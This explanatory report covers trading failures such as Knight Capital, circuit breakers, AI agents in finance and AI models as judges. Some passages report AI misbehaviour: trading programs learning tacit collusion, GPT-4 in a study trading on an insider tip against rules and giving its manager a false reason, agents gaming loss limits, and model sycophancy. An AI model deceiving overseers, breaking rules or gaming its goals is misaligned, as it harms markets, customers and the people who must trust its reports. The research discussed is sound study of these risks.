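The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code without retesting the old function. The 2012 update, which was meant to replace the function, reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the update, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

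When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it did not detect that the customers' orders were already complete. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. This left it with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

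Staff had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up on their main monitoring screen. But the screen didn't show the limits, had no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began making the same error.

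Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. The loss did not build up evenly, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. Still, people diagnose faults too slowly to prevent large losses in this kind of failure. Even if a team had found the fault in five minutes, which would be quick for a software error, Knight would already have lost about $50 million at the average rate.

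An automatic limit would have been much faster. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Knight's long and short positions combined grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, a connected limit would have stopped the orders in about a second.

Staff could also have stopped the orders by disconnecting the router, even without understanding the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A kill switch is of little use if nobody knows who may use it or when. A market-wide circuit breaker would not have helped either, because Knight was pushing some shares up and others down.

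The market access rule had already applied to Knight for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and had not considered what would happen if the router itself failed.

### Undoing trades

After a failure, exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning those at obviously wrong prices. On the evening of the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, cancelled trades at least 60% away from earlier prices. They chose that cut-off after the event, and someone who had bought at 59% below the earlier price kept a bargain that a buyer at 61% below lost.

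Uncertainty about which trades an exchange will cancel can make a crash worse. Suppose a trader buys a falling share and, to limit the risk, sells a related one. If the exchange later cancels only the purchase, the trader is left with the sale and can lose a lot of money. A cautious trader may therefore stay out when the market most needs buyers. In September 2010 the exchanges began a pilot with clearer rules for cancelling trades.

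Under the exchanges' usual procedure, a firm that wants a trade reviewed must ask within about 30 minutes. An exchange official decides, and the losing side can appeal to a panel. Under changes the exchanges adopted in 2022, a daytime trade within the price band generally stands, so officials and panels have much less to decide afterwards.

When an exchange decides whether to cancel trades, it also decides who should pay for a mistake. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the loss on the rest. If the exchange had cancelled every trade, people who had traded with Knight in good faith would have borne the cost instead, and brokers would have had less reason to test their software.

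### Do circuit breakers make falls worse?

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which can help trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a mathematical model that traders who fear being locked out will trade earlier, which can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect among investors who have bought shares with borrowed money. They cannot reduce their risk during a halt, so they sell as prices approach the threshold that triggers one.

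In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later, it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, in a market where large daily moves were common. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a small further fall would close the market until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell at once.

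The US thresholds, at 7% and 13%, are further apart. In March 2020, the 7% breaker halted trading on four days, and the index never went on to fall 13%. An industry working group that studied the halts concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. But the group included the exchanges that run the breakers, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt. The evidence supports designing breakers carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the magnet effect exists. A short pause that traders cannot easily predict, like the one in 2010, is less likely to make them rush to trade before it starts, but a longer one gives people more time to think. The regulators' advisory committee on the flash crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

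Halts can also fail when they cover only part of a market. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this worsened the crash, because orders could move to places with fewer buyers. Today's price bands and market-wide breakers apply across all US exchanges, which addresses much of this problem.

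Coordinating pauses across related products remains difficult, however. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* records that on 24 August 2015, E-Mini futures hit a 5% limit and paused for the five minutes before the stock market opened. The SEC later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a single share). Pausing some of the shares in a basket makes the basket harder for traders to value. The exchanges have since changed how paused shares reopen.

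### Markets without a common stop

These controls work best where trading is centralised, prices are public and an exchange can halt trading for everyone. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a 2026 speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, the economist Tobias Adrian warned that fast automated trading may spread to markets without these features. Circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private markets, or where trading is scattered across many venues. AI shortens the time needed to write and test a trading strategy, and AI agents that choose their own strategies would make trading even harder to monitor.

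Adrian gave no example of such a failure, but one could happen in corporate bonds. Many of these bonds trade through private negotiation between dealers and investors, and some go days without a trade. There may be no recent price on which to base a price band, and no single operator who can pause every negotiation. A dealer can switch off its own program, but that also removes a possible buyer, as happened in the stock market in 2010.

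Overnight share trading will present a milder version of the problem. US exchanges are extending trading to 23 hours a day, including hours when few people trade. In August 2026 the SEC approved temporary price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., due to start on 6 December. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the bands for most shares will extend at least 20% above and below their recent prices. If a share reaches the edge of its band, staff at the exchange where it is listed will decide whether to halt trading, as there will be no automatic pause. Any halt will last for the rest of the night session. The exchanges plan to collect data on how this works before proposing permanent rules.

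## Can AI agents trade, pay and lend without a person approving each step?

AI agents can place orders and make payments by themselves, but few financial firms let them do so freely. The program behind the flash crash followed a fixed rule, and anyone who read that rule could have worked out how much the program would sell if trading volume tripled. An agent instead receives a goal, such as "cut our holdings in airlines by Friday at a reasonable price". It reads the news, picks the shares and the timing, and changes its plan as prices move, so nobody can list its possible orders in advance.

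Some agents run on a language model. Others use reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which actions earn the most. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for risks to the financial system. His *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discusses "deep trading agents". Kitco (2024) describes these as semi-autonomous strategies that traders only partly understand because the strategies can change while running.

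Firms can apply the same price collars and position limits to AI agents as to other trading programs. But these checks can miss harm that builds up from individually acceptable orders. This could happen if many agents react the same way, if agents learn to collude, or if an agent's goals drift from what the firm intended.

### How much autonomy firms grant

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of AI use in UK finance in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 answered detailed questions about agents. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy.

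| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. Even counting plans for the next year, at most 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Four of the largest firms, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report retold in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

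Firms reported these figures themselves, and the survey gives a small insurer the same weight as a large bank. The regulators' 2024 survey also reported 2%, but that was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decisions, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The matching figures therefore do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

Other surveys have found very different results. CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The difference probably depends largely on what counts as autonomy. An agent that moves money between two accounts whenever a balance falls below €1,000 acts without approval, but it could fall under predefined rules in the UK survey.

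According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. A policy that puts a person on the loop achieves little if nobody monitors the system after launch.

### Many agents reacting alike

Markets absorb mistakes more easily when traders disagree, because a firm that wants to sell can find one that wants to buy. If many firms use the same language model and give it the same news, their agents may all try to sell at once.

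Even a small correlation between agents' orders can greatly widen the gap between buying and selling. Suppose 100 agents each want to buy or sell about 1,000 shares, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their orders, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The typical gap is then 1,000 × √(100 × (1 + 99*ρ*)) shares. If the orders are unrelated, most of them cancel out and the gap is 10,000 shares. It rises to about 33,000 at a correlation of 0.1 and about 71,000 at 0.5. Each agent's order is still 1,000 shares, so the larger gap would not trigger any firm's own limits.

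DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the relationships firms reported. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. These figures suggest that a faulty update could disrupt many firms at once. They are weaker evidence that the firms' agents would trade alike, because two firms can rent computers from the same company and run different models on them.

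An agent's trades depend on its instructions as well as its model. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market in which language models trade through an order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The models consistently followed their assigned strategies. A model told to look for undervalued shares may therefore buy while the same model, told to follow trends, sells. But if most firms write similar instructions, this consistency will make their agents more alike.

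In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes how the simulation puts language models in charge of simulated portfolios and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. They also plan to study markets under stress and ways of shaping the agents' behaviour. The comparison is useful because ordinary programs also herd, as they did in 2010. BIS has announced the design but no results, so the project does not yet show whether language models herd more than fixed-rule programs.

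Herding could also affect bank deposits. A bank might hold €10 billion in deposits and be able to pay out €2 billion the same day. If customers with 30% of the deposits had told their agents to move their savings when the bank's share price fell sharply, the agents could try to withdraw €3 billion within minutes of a fall. Every agent would be following its owner's instructions, and a stock exchange's circuit breaker would not stop the withdrawals. In November 2026, the FPC warned that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits in this way, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

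### Learning to collude

Traders collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. People usually have to agree to do this, which leaves evidence such as emails or witnesses. Programs that learn may reach the same result without exchanging messages.

Suppose two traders regularly learn that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy slowly, the price rises slowly and each earns $10,000 a day. If both buy fast, they push the price up sooner and each earns only $6,000. If one buys fast while the other buys slowly, the fast buyer earns $13,000 and the slow buyer earns $3,000. Buying fast therefore gains a trader $3,000 on the first day. But if the other trader responds by buying fast for the next two days, both earn $6,000 a day instead of $10,000, and the trader who bought fast first loses $8,000 over those two days. Both earn more by continuing to buy slowly,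 at the expense of the investors who sell to them too cheaply.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether programs would learn this by themselves in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulated market, a few informed traders know something about an asset's value. Other participants trade without that information, and a market maker sets the price. The informed traders are reinforcement-learning programs that start with no knowledge of each other's strategies. Each program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from every action in every situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. After each trade it updates the estimate:

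new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *γ* × best estimate for the next situation)

*α* sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and *γ* sets how much future profit counts. The formula has no term for other traders, yet the programs earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two separate causes. When prices contain little random noise, a program can infer from the price that a rival has traded aggressively, and it retaliates by doing the same for a while. This retaliation is the threat in the example above. When prices are noisy, the programs can reach the same outcome because they learn badly. Aggressive trading produces a wide spread of results, so a few unlucky trades can make it look worse than it is. The program then stops trying it and never discovers that it earns more on average.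 All the programs share this bias, so they all trade cautiously, and an investigator looking for retaliation would find none.

Economists measure the effect as the share of the gap between competitive and cartel profits that the programs capture. If the two traders above each earned $9,000, the share would be (9,000 − 6,000) ÷ (10,000 − 6,000), or 75%. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano and colleagues, 2020), tested programs that set the prices of goods. Two sellers typically captured 70% to 90% of the gap, and the share fell as more sellers were added.

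That decline is a good reason to doubt that collusion would be as strong in a busy share market, where thousands of traders compete and new ones can enter. These programs also need a very large number of rounds to learn, while real markets keep changing. Slow learning is less of an obstacle for language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had such models set prices in a simulated market. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and innocent-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Collusion is most plausible where a few similar agents dominate trading in one product.

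Neither price bands nor circuit breakers would detect it, because prices would not suddenly jump. Testing one agent alone would not reveal it either. Hall said in 2024 that firms should test their models extensively against each other before using them. But a firm can test only its own agents, and the agents it will meet in the market belong to competitors, so a regulator or an exchange would have to run a shared test.

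### Goals that drift

An agent pursues its goal as written, which may differ from what the firm wanted. If a firm tells an agent to earn as much as it can without ever recording a daily loss above €100,000, the agent could comply by taking fewer risks. It could also comply by keeping a falling bond that rarely trades, because the firm's accounts still show the last price and no loss appears until someone sells. A supervisor who watches only recorded losses will see no difference.

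An agent's behavior can also drift over time. A learning program that a firm retrains on recent profits may move away from the strategy that the risk team tested. In a long task, a language model may work from summaries of its earlier steps, and those summaries can lose a limit that someone set days earlier.

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had the language model GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio while its managers pressed for better results. The model then received an insider tip about a merger. In most runs it traded on the tip, although it had been told that the firm did not allow this, and it usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen at a firm today, because the researchers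 built the pressure into the scenario and the model is now old.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) concludes that recent incidents have further shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, as quoted in 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). If that comparison holds, a firm can rely less on good behaviour in a test than it could with an ordinary program.

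An agent that does exactly what its firm wants can still damage the market, for example by selling everything at the first sign of trouble. Hall listed this in 2024 as a conflict between an agent's incentives and the public good, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*. A firm has much less reason to fix an agent that makes money at the market's expense than one that loses the firm's money.

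### Approval, limits and a market-wide stop

Breeden (2026) argued in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, that it is probably unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the firm needs five people to supervise one agent. A person can still approve a few decisions, such as raising the agent's position limit.

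Breeden raised three other possibilities. Authorities could check whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, and agents' goals could include public policy objectives. New safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, could also limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These are questions for research, and the Bank has not proposed a rule.

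Circuit breakers already halt trading after a large fall, whether people or AI agents caused it. A stop designed for AI would add something only if it acted earlier or more narrowly, for instance by switching off every agent that runs on one faulty model. To do that, authorities would need to know which model produced each order and have the power to switch off agents at many firms at once. They would also risk removing buyers when buyers are most needed, as happened in the flash crash. Such a stop could help against herding or a shared fault, but it would do little about collusion, which gives no obvious signal to trigger it.

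To give an agent a goal such as "do not destabilise the market", someone must turn it into a measurable instruction. A ban on selling during a steep fall may prevent a pension fund's agent from raising cash the fund needs. If the instruction allows exceptions, every firm's agent may use them to sell at the same time.

The Bank's concern has grown over the past year. Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank expected risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", according to its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The FPC had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. The letter replied to a committee of MPs that had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and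 pointed to its simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The FPC still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, Business Quarter reports, and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

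International guidance is at an early stage. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter reports 12 practices, covering areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These mostly concern how a single firm runs its own systems. Better governance at each firm should reduce goal drift, but herding and collusion arise between firms, so agents owned by well-run firms can still all sell at once.

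### When an agent pays

Consumers have so far mostly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves, but Breeden says technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to let agents pay too. Her examples include asking an agent to "refill my fridge". Such purchases raise the questions of what the customer has consented to, who settles a dispute and who bears the loss.

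Suppose Ana tells a shopping agent to buy her groceries for up to €60 a week, and it orders €55 of food from a website that turns out to be fake. EU payment law generally requires banks to refund payments the customer did not authorise, but it gives much less protection for payments she authorised and later regrets. Ana authorised the agent but never saw this purchase. The bank can argue that her instruction covered it, Ana can argue that she did not consent to buying from a fake shop, and both can blame the company that built the agent. If the agent had instead bought €55 of dog food from a real shop and Ana had no dog, the shop would have done nothing wrong, and the dispute would be about whether the agent misread her instruction.

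Breeden considers consent especially difficult when one instruction covers many transactions. A detailed mandate with a list of approved shops, an expiry date and a spending cap would help. If Ana's bank sets the cap at €60 per purchase instead of €60 per week, an agent that places the same order 20 times can spend €1,200 without exceeding it. The bank should enforce the cap itself, because an agent that misreads Ana's instruction may misread the cap too.

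Business Quarter reports that to settle disputes, financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The FPC considers accountability, liability and compensation unresolved. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, which reduces fraud but can also tie customers to a bank's own agent. Breeden warns of "walled gardens" if AI firms and payment systems each develop their own rules for how agents deal with merchants. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

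Banks could also use agents to pay each other. A bank's cash manager has to make urgent payments on time while keeping enough in reserve for surprises, which sometimes means delaying less urgent ones. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested a general-purpose language model on simulated versions of this task. *From prompts to payments*, an account of the experiments, reports that the agent completed a series of these tasks quickly and coherently, and passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person.

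This kind of handover uses staff time well, but it relies on the agent to recognise what is unusual, so a fraudulent instruction that looks ordinary would go through without anyone seeing it. A fixed rule that sends every payment above €1 million to a person would catch some such instructions, because it does not depend on the agent's judgement.

### Where a person enters a lending decision

In the UK survey, at most 9% of firms expect agents to approve outcomes for customers. Other firms may still automate these decisions without agents, as lenders have long done by using statistical scores and fixed rules to approve or refuse loans.

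A typical arrangement uses two cut-offs. Suppose a lender's scoring model estimates each applicant's chance of default. Software approves everyone below 5%, refuses everyone above 15% and sends the rest to an underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications. Out of 1,000 applicants, the software approves 700 and refuses 180, and the underwriter reviews the other 120. At 20 minutes each, that takes one 40-hour working week. Reviewing all 1,000 in a week would take more than eight people.

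Lenders concentrate human review on borderline cases because a little extra information is most likely to change the decision there. But serious data errors tend to push people far from the border. Suppose Ana applies for a loan with a true risk of 8%, but her credit file contains a stranger's unpaid debt. If the mistake raises her estimated risk to 12%, an underwriter sees the file and may notice the wrong name. If it raises the estimate to 30%, the software refuses her without an employee seeing the file. As with Ana's benefit claim, sending any file with conflicting information to a person would help.

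People are also involved earlier, when managers choose the cut-offs, and later, if a refused applicant challenges the result. The company that calculates the score may effectively decide the outcome before the lender is involved. For that reason, the EU's top court held in its SCHUFA judgment that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

An agent could change the underwriter's job even if it couldn't approve anything. It might collect Ana's bank statements, email her employer and write a one-page assessment. This would count as decision support, the most common and apparently safest use in the UK survey. But if the agent never requests the document that shows the debt belongs to someone else, its assessment can mislead the underwriter, just as an incomplete case summary can mislead a judge. Lenders could look for such errors with the test the EDPS recommends,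 in which staff decide some cases without the software.

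## Could an AI system decide court cases as well as a judge?

In experiments, the best AI models apply clear rules to settled facts more consistently than judges do. There is much less evidence about how well AI does the rest of a judge's work, and lawyers disagree about whether strict rule-following makes a good judge.

Suppose Ana takes the refusal of her housing benefit to court. The judge has to find the facts, such as whether the €6,000 was back pay, then choose the rule that governs such payments and apply it. The judge may also have some discretion, for example over whether to accept an appeal filed a week late. Finally, the judge must give reasons that Ana and the agency can check.

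The experiments below barely test fact-finding, because the researchers gave the models facts that someone had already settled. In a real hearing, Ana's employer might insist that the €6,000 was a bonus, and the judge would have to decide whom to believe. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes testing this ability by giving an AI system and experienced judges the same witness recordings and documents, from cases where the organisers know the truth because conclusive evidence turned up later. Some witnesses would be lying and others honestly mistaken. Most real disputes never produce such evidence, but Volokh points out that this makes human judges equally hard to check.

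### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The appeal closely followed a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting atrocities by supporting the forces that committed them. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

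Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by varying the precedent and the defendant. Participants received either an earlier ruling that required specific direction, which supported reversing the conviction, or one that did not, which supported upholding it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's character was meant to be legally irrelevant, so someone who simply followed the law would respond only to the precedent.

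Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 students, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. The differences they report between the groups imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
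| Precedent supports reversal, sympathetic defendant | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Precedent supports reversal, unsympathetic defendant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges'. A precedent for reversal made GPT-4o 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction but had no statistically significant effect on the judges. An unsympathetic defendant made the judges 35 points more likely to uphold it but had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4o.

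GPT-4o's decisions shifted with precedent, but it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of runs when precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, since most real appeals fail. The evidence about the judges is also limited, because only about eight judges decided each version and most of the sympathy effect came from one version. The precedent was not binding on them, and a judge could argue that remorse is evidence of the defendant's earlier intentions.

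The judges' written reasons did not show what had influenced their decisions, and none mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, and the judges did so in 61% of theirs. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. GPT-4o never did this, but the judges had only an hour.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy, it still ignored sympathy and also stopped responding to precedent. They then told it to decide as a legal realist. Realists believe judges weigh justice and consequences as well as rules, and often believe they should. In the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the rule.

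Posner and Saran reran the case on six newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and got mostly similar results. Only GPT-4.1 decided more like the judges than like the students, though a few models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic cues because it received the longest documents as summaries. But the cues were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it received in full.

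### A car accident and two kinds of law

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested models on a routine case, because a war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's usual work. 61 US federal judges had already decided the case in a study by Klerman and Spamann. A driver has an accident that severely injures his friend, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

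In half the versions, the case is in Wyoming, where a clear rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived, which was never the state of the accident. They also varied the state of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions. Each model's score is the share of its decisions that matched the answer Klerman and Spamann considered legally correct.

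| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Newer models have since overtaken all of these, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule. It apparently always chose the state where both people lived. A court that used it would have made the same mistake in every Wyoming case.

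The judges' departures also had a pattern. Sympathy for either party made no significant difference, but the judges seem to have disliked the cap, applying it in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%. They had read a gruesome account of the victim's injuries, and many American judges consider such caps unjust. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down. Kansas's did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment.

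The 52% figure probably exaggerates how often the judges were wrong. Averaged over the versions of the case, the judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer, because judges applying it may also consider where the injury happened. Under Wyoming's rule, which gives a clear answer, GPT-5 beat the judges by about 23 percentage points, less than half the overall gap.

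### Weighing one interest against another

Many cases require a judge to weigh competing interests without a rule that ranks them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model that OpenAI has since followed with stronger ones, on 22 recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases, the Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.

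GPT-5.4 nearly always addressed all four questions. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the Court's and gave it average scores between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, depending on the instructions. But it predicted the outcome correctly in only 77% to 82% of cases. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 77% of cases, just one case fewer than GPT-5.4's best result. Higher scores for reasoning did not go with more correct outcomes.

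One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey. The Court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large amounts of loose paper for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point. It also wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the restriction unlawful, but did not decide whether it was. Some of these errors may have occurred because the model, unlike the Court, did not have the parties' arguments.

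These results suggest that models do better where a rule settles the case than where a judge must weigh interests. The comparison with GPT-5's perfect score is only rough, because the two studies used different tests and no judges took the second test.

GPT-5.4 also does a lot of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI does not disclose that reasoning. Raina and colleagues warn that the stated reasons for its decision may therefore not be the ones that produced it.

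### How far can an advocate sway an AI judge?

A court has to listen to both sides, so a good judge must be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better lawyer always wins regardless of the merits. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how open AI models are to persuasion. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 short arguments. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials with 20 configurations as judges, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning.

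Every advocate argued for both sides of every case, so a judge that ignored the arguments should have let each advocate win about half the time. For each pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis calculated:

persuadability = |wins of the first − wins of the second| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means it made no difference who argued, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won.

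All 20 configurations were persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time. If Ana had a poor lawyer and the agency had a good one, that difference could decide her case.

Legally irrelevant changes also affected the models' decisions. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. It changed least often with Gemini 3.1 Pro and most often with GPT-5-nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning. The models' decisions also varied from run to run when they saw no arguments, but usually by less.

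A low persuadability score can mean that a model holds its own view or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish the two, Suttle and Lillis gave each model only an argument against its earlier decision. The larger GPT and Gemini models changed their answer in fewer than a fifth of trials, whereas GPT-5-nano, which had looked hard to persuade, did so in about four-fifths. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its answer in 11% of trials when given only the argument, but in 55% when also given its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

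The study did not test human judges, who also respond to good lawyers, so it cannot show whether AI judges are easier to sway. As a safeguard, a court could run each case in both orders and send it to a human judge if the results differ.

### Is a strict judge a better judge?

Legal formalists want judges to apply the law as it stands, and many would welcome GPT-5's consistency. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) describes an imaginary new country where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run model, "Judge.AI", applies them. People could also ask the model for an opinion before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a law, have to accept such a system.

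Volokh expects AI judges to avoid some human prejudices, such as favouring charming litigants or lawyers who are the judge's friends. They could learn other prejudices from biased past cases, so Volokh would vet the training data and test for bias. Such tests are easier to run on software than on people. A court can give a model the same case hundreds of times, changing only the claimant's race, but a judge would remember the case.

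Realists answer that judges sometimes depart from a rule because it would produce an injustice its drafters did not foresee. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided like the students. They argue that it must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. That conclusion is too strong, because students could be better at ignoring a defendant's character and still be worse at most of a judge's work.

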